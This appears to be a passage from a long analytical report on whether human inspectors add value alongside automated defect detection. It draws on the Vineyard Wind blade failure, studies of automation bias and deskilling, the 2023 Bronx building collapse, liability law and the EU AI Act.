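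The conditions don't include a test of how many bonding faults the experts can find. They also apply only to Vineyard Wind, so they aren't a general rule for wind farms. They use yet another scale, in which "Cat 0" means a blade is fit to use as it is, and "Cat 1" means "reinforce" and can include a glue line that is too narrow. On EPRI's scale, a category 1 finding needs no repair.

The New Bedford Light found that Vineyard Wind had also removed blades made at the French factory. The Interior Department said the owner had made that decision itself.

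### What the contract supplied

Vineyard Wind withheld about $308 million under its $1.3 billion supply contract with a GE Vernova subsidiary because of the failed blade and the delays, according to Insurance Journal's *Vineyard Wind Sues to Block GE Vernova From Abandoning Wind Farm* (2026). An engineer had put the damages owed at about $850 million, according to radio station CAI's *Judge sides with Vineyard Wind in lawsuit against GE Renewables* (2026). The contract set conditions that each turbine had to meet before the owner took it over. As of April 2026, none of the 62 turbines had met them, according to Vineyard Wind's complaint, quoted in Nantucket Current's *Vineyard Wind Sues Turbine Manufacturer To Stop It From Backing Out*.

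Such terms give a manufacturer a strong financial reason to find defects and hold it accountable to its customer when it misses them. But they did not stop the faulty blades from reaching the sea. Manufacturers generally don't disclose their acceptance criteria, according to EPRI, which makes it hard for an owner to check their work. Withholding payment is also risky when the owner still needs the supplier. GE tried to leave the project over the unpaid sums, and a judge ordered it to stay, partly because the turbines needed its "proprietary know-how".

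The role of insurers is less clear. In *From renewable energy to critical infrastructure*, Rivers, an executive at the inspection-robot maker BladeBUG, argues that reliability underpins "insurance confidence". Insurers certainly have a reason to care about inspections, but this does not establish that they require a person to review the images, or what evidence they accept from AI. A consultancy writing in the trade magazine PES complains that much of the industry still treats inspection as a "discretionary cost item", so any pressure from insurers is probably uneven.

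Neither kind of agreement gives outsiders a say in how carefully anyone inspects the blades. Nantucket's businesses received a $10.5 million settlement from GE Vernova, but only after the debris had reached their beaches. The lawsuit has revealed some of the manufacturer's findings, though as described by a company seeking damages. The federal investigation could provide an independent account, but it was still unfinished in July 2026, McGrady reported in *Two Years After Vineyard Wind Blade Failure, Government Investigation Still Not Completed*. By then, the government had announced it was merging BSEE into another agency.

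## How much a human check adds to automated detection

How much accuracy a person adds to automated detection depends mostly on what the person examines. A verifier who sees only the machine's alarms cannot catch what the machine misses, yet catching misses is the usual argument for keeping people alongside automated detection, as all six industries still do.

### One batch, two kinds of check

Suppose a plant has 10,000 components, 100 of them defective. A machine detects 90 of the defects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 sound components, producing 495 false alarms. Only about 15 percent of its 585 alarms point to real defects.

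If a machine detects 90 of 100 defects, it misses 10. An inspector who examines every component without seeing the machine's results, and who finds 70 percent of defects, will find 7 of those 10, leaving 3 undetected. A verifier who sees only the alarms, and who wrongly dismisses 5 percent of the real ones, will lose another 4.5 defects on average. That leaves 14.5 undetected, compared with 10 if nobody had checked the alarms.

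False calls move the other way. Suppose the inspector also wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound components, the plant acts on anything that either the inspector or the machine reports, and the verifier correctly rejects 80 percent of the false calls:

| | Defects missed, of 100 | False calls left |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 | 495 |
| Machine plus an inspector who examines everything | 3 | about 965 |
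| Machine plus a verifier who reviews alarms | 14.5 | 99 |

A verifier therefore mainly removes false calls. This is valuable because each false call could mean a needless repair or a closed lane, but people who defend the human role on grounds of accuracy usually have a different benefit in mind.

A verifier can improve detection indirectly by clearing the extra false calls from a more sensitive machine, which makes it practical for the plant to use one. But the gain may be small. Suppose a lower threshold lets the machine find 95 defects instead of 90 but triples the false calls. The verifier must now check 1,580 alarms and, at the same 5 percent error rate, keeps 90.25 real defects, barely more than the 90 the original machine found by itself. With so many alarms, a verifier may also check only some of them, which is one possible reason a team in New York missed the loose coping stone.

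### When both miss the same defects

If a machine misses a share *m*₁ of defects and an inspector misses a share *m*₂, and their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is *m*₁*m*₂. In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 defects in 100. Real checks are rarely so independent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula for joint errors that allows for this. Applied to missed defects, it is

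P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of misses. It is zero if knowing that the machine missed a defect says nothing about whether the inspector will, and it rises as they tend to miss the same ones. For the machine and inspector in the example:

| Correlation | Defects missed by both, of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 |
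| 0.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.51 | 10 |

When the correlation between the machine's misses and the inspector's is about 0.51, the inspector misses all ten defects that the machine missed. The inspector still finds 70 percent of defects overall, so testing the inspector alone would not show that the human check adds no detections.

*Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* tested five inspectors on simulated weld X-rays containing 105 cracks, and repeated the test with the same images about a week later. The researchers then estimated how deep a crack had to be for an inspector to just notice it. The median was 33 microns, about a thirtieth of a millimetre. This threshold varied more from crack to crack (a standard deviation of 14.9 microns) than from inspector to inspector (4.1 microns). Tight cracks, and cracks under thick or uneven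 metal, were hard for all the inspectors to see.

By these estimates, an inspector has a 50 percent chance of missing a crack of median depth. If misses were unrelated, two inspectors would both miss it 25 percent of the time. With the measured variation, they would both miss it about 43 percent of the time, so the second inspector adds little. The exact figure is uncertain because five inspectors are too few to measure the differences between people well, and two of them were inexperienced.

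Software and inspectors reading the same X-ray work from the same faint signal, so they will probably miss some of the same defects. Using an ultrasonic probe or tapping a wall with a mallet provides different evidence. An inspector with another source of evidence has a better chance of finding what the software missed, even if the inspector is less accurate overall. The inspector must still be able to reach the defect, which inspectors at the Memphis bridge probably did not do.

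A plant may also become too confident if it overlooks the overlap between the information its inspectors and its software use. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a decision-maker who treats a personal judgement and an AI's output as separate evidence when they partly rest on the same information, and so counts the shared part twice. If an engineer and a program both find no defect in a blurred drone photograph, they may agree only because the photograph is too blurred to show one.

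Making an AI err differently from people appears hard when both use the same information. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models' errors did not naturally differ enough from people's on a range of forecasting tests, and that prompting the models to err differently had little effect. Forecasting differs greatly from crack detection, however, and inspectors can use another sensor, an option forecasters often lack.

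### What people do once they see the machine's answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine did not flag, even when the automation did not use AI. It also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort.

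In the experiment closest to industrial inspection, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023, *Lean back or lean in?*) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 images, but it missed 5 of 24 defects in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these 5 defects, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

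The students who worked alone and those who worked with the robot all uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot kept up the movements of a search but paid less attention to what they saw. If that is right, a record of where an inspector looked, or for how long, is weak evidence of a careful check. Although they were not trained inspectors, the students working with the robot still found two-thirds of the defects it missed, so their check was useful. But they missed about twice as many of these defects as the students working alone.

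Factory workers may look less carefully for defects when a machine is also checking. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection robot on a production line for kitchen hoods. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82 percent fewer times with the robot running, and the check took 61 seconds per hood instead of 82. The researchers count this as a reduction in visual workload, but it also gave operators fewer chances to notice defects the machine missed. The harm was probably limited here, because the software was about 85 percent accurate and most of its errors were false alarms. It would matter more with a machine that missed many defects.

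The size of the bias varies a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. Participants identified an object, saw advice that was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 percent. The cadets' training may have helped them resist wrong advice, but it did not make them more willing to follow correct advice. The experiment measured the effect of wrong advice, not of a machine failing to flag a problem, which is usually the greater danger in inspection.

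Laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker among experts doing something close to their real job. Mighty's aircraft inspectors are a counterexample because they left most of the software's errors uncorrected, but there were only two of them.

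### When a team beats its better member

Even a biased verifier might be worth having if people and machines together outperform either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

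The result depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In over 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. In one set of experiments they cite, people were 81 percent accurate at classifying birds and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 69 percent.

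The experiments suggest that inspection may suffer when a human verifier can dismiss alarms from a machine that is more accurate than the verifier. They date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the machine is now likely to outperform the person in more tasks. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

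However, the analysis is a poor guide to hands-on inspection. It includes only tasks that the person and the AI could each do alone, and in most of them each made the complete decision. An engineer who taps a wall after a drone has photographed it does something the drone can't. A missed crack and a false call can also count equally in a general accuracy score, but bridge owners don't consider them equally bad.

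Some newer experiments are more encouraging. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people searching video games for visual defects found more with AI help, including subtle and hard-to-see ones. The AI's mistakes worsened their performance, but less so when they also had detailed information about the defects. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a workplace experiment in which no worker alone could match an AI that was 85 percent accurate. All of them improved with its help, and some outperformed it. But when others could see how much the workers relied on the AI, about a quarter fewer outperformed it. An employer who tracks how often inspectors agree with the software could therefore discourage them from taking good advice.

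### Why rare defects are harder to find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it is a serious problem for inspection because most of what inspectors examine has no defects. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* points to the paradox that the work is tedious and repetitive but demands constant alertness.

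*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51 percent of them. A majority vote among seven students missed slightly more, because if each person is more likely than not to miss a target, most of the group will usually miss it too. Two inspectors would miss fewer targets if a report from either one were enough to prompt action, but they would also make more false calls.

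Automated screening changes how often the inspectors who follow it see defects. In the batch of 10,000 components, 1 percent are defective. A verifier who reviews the alarms finds real defects in 15 percent of cases, which should make them easier to recognise. But the 9,415 components that the machine passed contain only 10 defects, or about one in 940. Searching them is a far duller job than inspection was before automation, and because of the prevalence effect, an inspector will probably find fewer of the missed defects than the 70 percent assumed in the example.

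### Whether inspectors lose the skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. If this happens to inspectors, a human check will become less useful over time.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at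 least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

The study compared two periods without assigning doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before using the AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors found more while using the AI and showed no significant gain or loss after they stopped.

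The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the Polish data, the odds of finding a growth were 31 percent lower after AI arrived, but a true reduction of only 11 percent would also fit. In Norway, the result for experienced doctors would fit anything from a 24 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Both are compatible with a modest loss of skill, though they measured slightly different things. There is also some evidence that learning with AI helps. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors after their training and found that those who had learned with AI did better when working independently.

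The colonoscopy findings apply best to a technician who, like the doctors, still searches every image but sees the software's marks on it, as when checking photographs of an aircraft. A track inspector who goes out half as often, or a nuclear analyst who reads a few percent of the recording, loses much of the practice, so the studies may understate their risk of losing skill. The doctors also found something in more than a quarter of their procedures, while some inspectors may go months without finding a serious defect. A plant could check for lost skill directly by giving its analysts a blind test without the software every year and comparing their scores over time.

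### Inspecting before seeing the machine's result

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to hide the machine's result until the inspector has recorded a judgement. The circuit-board experiment supports this, since people found more defects without the robot's marks. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

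A later study, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), suggests that the benefit can be small. People searched noisy images, modelled on mammograms, for a letter E that appeared in 10 percent of them. Those working alone found 40 percent of the letters. Pairs whose members could not see each other's results found 71 percent between them, slightly more than the 64 percent expected from two independent searchers.

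In a second experiment, the second searcher saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first searchers, and made fewer false calls. When the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter of the images, second searchers found 34 percent of the letters and first searchers found 44 percent, but the difference was too small to be conclusive in a group of this size. Pairs found 67 percent, close to the result without marks. Cymek concludes that neither arrangement was clearly better.

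Hiding the machine's result from the inspector also loses the time the machine would save. If an owner cannot afford a full second search, the inspector could do part of the work before seeing the machine's marks, which would at least show how much the marks change the inspector's judgement.

### Planting known defects

Managers can make sure inspectors see defects more often by adding fake ones. Airport scanners do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Inspection companies could do the same with ultrasonic recordings or drone photographs, using virtual flaws like those that developers already use to train software. This would be much harder when people inspect a bridge or façade in person, because someone would have to attach convincing fake cracks to the structure and remove them afterwards.

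Epping and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a commercial platform where people label medical images for prize money. One-third of the images had known answers, and the 290 participants learned after each of these whether they had been right. Cancerous cells made up 20 percent of the remaining images. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer of them in the other images but also labeled more noncancerous cells as cancerous.

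Participants who gave a probability instead of a yes or no tended to put it too low when cancerous cells were rare. The researchers also used the known images to measure and correct this bias. When cancerous cells made up 20 percent of both the known images and the others, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28 percent of cancerous cells. The combined and corrected probabilities missed about 9 percent, with a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent.

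Planted defects probably have to appear often to keep people alert. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own. Right after an obvious failure by the agent, participants caught and fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but one planted crack a month is unlikely to do much to keep an inspector alert. Planting it would still help measure how many defects the inspector finds.

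### Auditing what the machine passed

In a random audit, an inspector examines a sample of the components that raised no alarm. Such an audit finds few isolated defects. If the inspector examines a tenth of the 9,415 components that passed and finds 70 percent of the defects among them, the audit will find, on average, 0.7 of the 10 defects that automated detection missed, and it has a 48 percent chance of finding none.

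Audits are much better at revealing that a machine has stopped working properly. Suppose a dirty lens or a new type of damage raises the number of missed defects from 10 to 100. The chance that the same audit finds at least one is then

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.7)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999,

and it will find 7 on average, enough to show that something has changed. The argument for audits rests on this arithmetic more than on experiments, and it assumes that the inspector can see what the machine can't.

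### Sending people where the sensor is weak

If engineers know where a machine performs badly, they can send inspectors there. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed defects are among 2,000 components that the camera captures poorly. An inspector who examines only those components will find 5.6 of the missed defects on average, compared with 7 for examining all 10,000 and 1.4 for examining 2,000 chosen at random. This concentration of defects is hypothetical, but real sensors have known gaps. For example, track geometry systems cannot directly check joint bars and switches.

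There is little direct evidence for dividing the work this way. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. These showed an average gain of 0.22 standard deviations over the better of the person or the AI alone, but the uncertainty was so large that the true effect could be a loss. The case for dividing the work depends more on the known physical limits of each sensor.

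A human check adds less if software chooses the cases by its own confidence, since a model can be confidently wrong about a kind of damage that was absent from its training data. The choice can also distort the inspector's judgement. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods by which software passes difficult cases to a person. On chest X-rays, where about 3 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods passed on a much larger share of the images with a collapsed lung than of the others. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. Those who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who received an even mix.

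Pesenti and colleagues think participants began to doubt their answers because the same one kept coming up. An inspector who sees a long run of real cracks might similarly start to dismiss some of them, although an inspector would know more about cracks than the participants knew about galaxies. Telling inspectors roughly what mix to expect, or adding some ordinary cases to the queue, might prevent this, but the experiment tested neither remedy.

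## Accountability and the regulator's reasons for keeping the rule

Requiring a human inspector who adds little to detection may still be worthwhile if somebody has to answer for the result. Supporters of this argument expect accountability to make inspectors more careful before an accident and to give victims and regulators someone to pursue after one. A partial building collapse in the Bronx in 2023 shows how far an engineer's sign-off achieved these aims in one case. Regulators also have their own reasons for keeping human inspectors, some of which have little to do with how well anyone finds cracks.

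### What a signature does

The person who signs an inspection has a duty of care, a legal obligation to work as carefully as a competent member of the profession would. If carelessness leads to an injury, the victim may be able to sue. A licensed signer can also lose the right to practise.

A signed finding can also force other people to act. A New York façade inspector who finds an unsafe condition must notify the city immediately, and the public is then protected from falling material. An airliner cannot return to service after maintenance until an authorised person certifies the work. An unsigned drone survey has no such effect, even if it shows the same defect.

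The New York Board of Regents' rules on professional misconduct bar engineers from sealing documents unless they have done the work or thoroughly reviewed it. In a 2024 case, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers accepted an engineer's use of AI tools but objected to a cursory review of the output. An engineer who signs an AI-assisted survey therefore probably cannot excuse a missed crack by blaming the software.

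New York depends on these signatures because it cannot inspect everything itself. The city has more than 1.1 million buildings and a little over 540 building inspectors, according to *City Suspends Inspection Authority For Engineer* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2023). That is about 2,000 buildings for each inspector.

### Who answers when software misses a defect

Suppose software searches 10,000 drone photographs of a façade and misses a cracked windowsill, which later falls on someone. Four parties might have prevented the accident, and each has a possible defence:

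| | What it controlled | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The budget, the choice of survey and the repairs | It hired a qualified professional and followed the rule |
| Responsible inspector | What to examine and whether to trust the software | A competent engineer could have missed the crack too |
| Software supplier | The training data, detection threshold and updates | The contract limits its liability, or the photographs were poor |
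| Regulator | The rule and the audits | The law often protects an agency's policy choices from lawsuits |

The supplier may be the hardest party for a victim to hold liable. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, describes how contractual limits on liability distance the organisations that create AI from the harm it causes. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

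The type of software also affects how clearly people can divide responsibility. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) observe that a tool built for one task has a limited output, so it is clear where a person's responsibility begins. A program that marks cracks on a photograph is such a tool. If a general-purpose model also diagnoses the cause and drafts the repair plan, the engineer has to check a chain of reasoning, and it becomes harder to say afterwards whose judgement failed.

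Liability can also discourage human involvement if only an algorithm can meet the required standard of care, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop*. If software became much better than people at finding cracked sills, a court might find an engineer negligent for using only binoculars.

### The engineer's error in the Bronx

On 11 December 2023, one corner of a six-storey apartment building at 1915 Billingsley Terrace collapsed from the roof to the cellar. Nobody died or was seriously injured, but more than 100 residents had to leave their homes. One engineer had signed both the building's recent façade reports and its repair drawings. The city suspended the engineer from inspecting façades, but the error that led to the collapse was in the repair drawings.

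In 2014 the engineer reported façade damage that needed repair by February 2017, according to the New York City Department of Buildings' *FEU Inspection Report* (2024). The owner did not fix it, and the engineer classed the building as unsafe in 2020 and again in 2021. By the day of the collapse, the inspector's authority had led to two violations and a sidewalk shed, which was still standing, but no completed repair. None of the façade reports listed the part that later failed, a brick pier at the corner of the cellar.

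The 2023 repair drawings called for replacing bricks in that pier and used a standard detail for a cavity wall, in which the outer bricks do not hold up the building. The pier was solid brick and supported the corner of every floor above. The drawings required neither temporary supports nor probes to find out how the pier was built. The original 1926 plans showed the pier, and the engineer could have requested them from the department's archive.

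Investigators calculated that the pier carried about 232,000 pounds but had a safe capacity of about 220,000. Each brick removed from a horizontal slice of the pier reduced that capacity by about 8,000 pounds, so removing ten would have left 140,000 pounds, or 60 percent of the load. On the day of the collapse, workers used a chipping gun to remove bricks without any supports in place. The pier buckled, and the corner came down about three and a half minutes later.

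The engineer had "professionally certified" the drawings, which means the city relied on the engineer's own statement that the plans complied with the code and could approve them without a full review by its examiners. The engineer's signature therefore replaced an independent check. A general note on the drawings made the contractor responsible for bracing the work but did not show where braces were needed.

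Crack-detection software would not have corrected the drawings, because they were wrong about the pier's function rather than its condition. It might have given a warning later, since a video from 29 October showed severe cracks and displaced bricks at the pier. Security footage also helped to establish responsibility. The contractor's workers told investigators that nobody had touched the pier that day, but the footage showed them removing bricks while the permit holder gave instructions.

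### What the penalty achieved

The city suspended the engineer's authority to inspect façades within days and at first sought to revoke it permanently. In February 2024, the city and the engineer settled without a disciplinary hearing. *Mayor Adams Announces Two-Year Suspension for Professional Engineer* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2024) reports that the engineer accepted a two-year suspension from façade inspections and a $10,000 fine. The engineer had four months to finish inspections already under way, provided another firm reviewed the reports.

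The city could not take away the engineer's licence because the state controls it. The New York State Education Department's Office of the Professions investigates such cases and the Board of Regents decides them, according to the department's *Enforcement Actions*. The New York City Department of Buildings' *City Releases Investigation Report Into 2023 Bronx Building Collapse* (2024) reported that the state was still reviewing this case in November 2024. The contractor faced a maximum penalty of $50,000.

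Having a named engineer helped the city respond. It knew whose work to stop, and it audited all 368 façade reports the engineer had recently filed. Without a signature linking those buildings, the city would have had more difficulty knowing where the same mistake might recur.

The deterrent is less impressive. The fine comes to about $27 for each of the 368 reports, although losing two years of façade work probably cost far more. Deterrence also depends on the chance of a penalty. Suppose an engineer saves $1,000 by skipping a probe, and skipping it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a failure that investigators trace back to the engineer. The penalty would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh the saving.

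If the city instead re-examined one wall in 50 at random and found half of such omissions in those walls, the chance of getting caught would be 1 percent, and a penalty above $100,000 would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that routine audits would deter shortcuts better than harsher punishment after rare collapses. Neither audits nor harsher punishment would do much to deter an engineer who sincerely believed that a pier carried no load.

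After the collapse, the city moved towards doing more of its own checks and committed $4.7 million to a new inspection unit. The unit uses predictive software to identify neglected buildings and unsafe contractors. The software determines where the city's inspectors go, so they don't have to wait for a private engineer to report a problem.

The engineer's penalty did not compensate the tenants, who had to pursue the landlords separately. The Legal Aid Society's *LAS Sues on Behalf of Tenants in Collapsed Bronx Building* describes a lawsuit over more than 133 housing violations that also sought to make the landlords rebuild. The landlords agreed to rebuild, although the tenants' lawyer said in the Bronx Times article *Final report finds faulty engineering plans caused 1915 Billingsley Terrace building collapse* that the law did not necessarily require it. The Legal Aid Society's *On the One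 Year Anniversary of Collapsed Bronx Building* (2024) reports that the destroyed apartments were still uninhabitable a year after the collapse, even though the tenants' lawyers had filed a contempt motion.

### When the required person only absorbs blame

Holding the engineer in the Bronx responsible was fair because the engineer could have ordered probes or supports. It is less fair to hold someone responsible when the rule requires that person but they have little control over the outcome. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of its nearest human operator.

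One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of an important water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic system had started. Early news coverage blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this explanation left out the control room's designers and the managers who had ignored earlier problems with clogged filters.

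Crootof and colleagues explain why a company might want a human to make the final decision. If liability falls on whoever makes it, a developer can reduce its own exposure by leaving it to somebody else. They write that this incentive "carries no requirement that the human be effective".

Adding a person can also reduce a developer's regulatory costs. In the United States, some medical software does not need approval as a medical device if a health professional can independently review its recommendations. EASA has suggested that an aviation AI tool may not need qualification when people fully verify its output, which could create a similar incentive. The agency would have to make sure that people actually did the verification.

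Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and raises a broader objection, that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies call for and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Few inspection rules in this field would meet that standard, since most specify an inspector's qualifications but not how many defects the inspector must find.

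A technician with four to seven seconds for each photograph of an airliner could easily become a crumple zone, as could a nuclear analyst who reads only the 3 percent of the data that software has flagged. Either might take the blame for a defect they had almost no chance of finding. The Memphis bridge is a mixed case, because the inspector whom Arkansas fired had a duty to examine the girder, but the state's own quality checks also failed to reveal the crack for years.

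### Making responsibility real, or moving it

A person held responsible for a decision should have enough time, authority and access to justify that responsibility. Under European data-protection guidance quoted by Crootof and colleagues, human involvement counts only if the person has "authority and competence to change the decision". An inspector would also need access to the evidence the software did not flag and to the object being inspected.

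Investigators can assign blame more fairly by asking whether a competent person with the same images and the same time would probably have found the defect. If not, the fault lies mainly with whoever arranged the work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that many failures are outside the human's control and that the law should assign responsibility according to the type of arrangement.

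Giving reviewers real responsibility is expensive, because automation saves the owner much less money if reviewers have time to examine everything. People may also hesitate to use the formal authority they have. BNSF's track inspectors could report conditions that required a speed restriction, but federal investigators found them reluctant to do so.

Lawmakers could instead make the owner or the supplier pay for harm from a missed defect even if nobody was careless. Under such strict liability, an owner would have good reason to choose the mix of people and machines that prevented the most harm for the money, so the rule would not have to specify the mix. Medicine offers a partial precedent. Crootof and colleagues note that IDx-DR, an AI system that makes a diagnosis without a clinician, is covered by malpractice insurance.

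European suppliers will soon face more of this liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove negligence, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A single missed crack may not prove a defect, because even very good inspection software misses some.

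Strict liability also fails if the owner cannot pay. The Bronx building belonged to 1915 Realty LLC. If a company like that owns little besides the building, a large court award could exceed its assets, so lawmakers would probably have to require insurance. Holding suppliers liable instead works poorly when they control neither the quality of the photographs nor the repairs. Compensation also comes after the damage, as it did at Vineyard Wind.

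Accountability is a good reason to name someone who must act on a defect and answer for ignoring it, but a weaker reason to require that person to search for the defect by eye. An engineer could sign for a survey that software carried out, provided the engineer chose the method, knew its measured detection rate and could order a closer look.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

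These duties are closer to supervising a machine than inspecting an object. Article 14 does not generally require a person to confirm each result, and it does not require anyone to touch a wall or weld. An owner could comply with it and still break a national rule that requires hands-on inspection.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes inspection software as high-risk only in certain cases. The software qualifies if it is a product covered by listed EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. It also qualifies if it has a use listed in the Act, such as serving as a safety component in the operation of road traffic or the supply of electricity. Aviation and rail products mostly fall under their own safety laws instead.

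On that wording, software that looks for cracks in ordinary façades would probably not be high-risk. Software that screens nuclear components or turbine blades might be, if a regulator considered it a safety component of the electricity supply. The Act does not mention either use, so this is an inference. The Act also exempts some listed uses that only improve work a person has already completed. A program that checks an engineer's finished report could therefore avoid duties that would apply if it screened the images first.

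An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Medical device factories show how difficult compliance could be. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) examined AI that inspects the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, during manufacture. They assume the Act classes this software as high-risk, but acknowledge that this is their own inference. The inference is open to question because an inspection camera stays in the factory and is not a component of the pacemaker.

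If they are right, manufacturers will need data that represent every kind of defect, although defects are rare and hard to simulate. For high-risk inspections, manufacturers typically aim to show with 95 percent confidence that a method is 99 percent reliable. That means testing 299 defective units without a miss, as it does for flaws in nuclear components. Good practice is for defective units to make up 25 to 50 percent of the test, so the full test would need about 600 to 1,200 units. Manufacturers may use artificial defects, but they must show that these resemble real ones.

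Zanon Diaz and colleagues expect other burdens. Manufacturers already keep some validation records for more than 70 years, and storing huge sets of training images for that long could be too expensive. Manufacturers would also have to monitor a frozen model for changes in the images it receives, which existing device rules do not generally require. Zanon Diaz and colleagues also consider current tools for explaining a model's decisions too immature for formal quality control.

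These requirements apply to the software, while people still do most of the inspecting. Zanon Diaz and colleagues cite an estimate that human error contributes to about a third of all nonconformances in device and drug manufacturing. If a regulator requires extensive proof for automated inspection and little for human inspection, a manufacturer may keep the less accurate method because it is easier to get approved.

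### Why a regulator keeps the rule

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) is puzzled that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields. The regulator's own position partly explains this preference.

Nobody has to justify an existing rule again each year, but anyone who wants to change it must supply evidence. American law reinforces this. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for rescinding a safety rule. But an agency cannot simply rely on that burden of proof, as BNSF's court victory over its track waiver showed.

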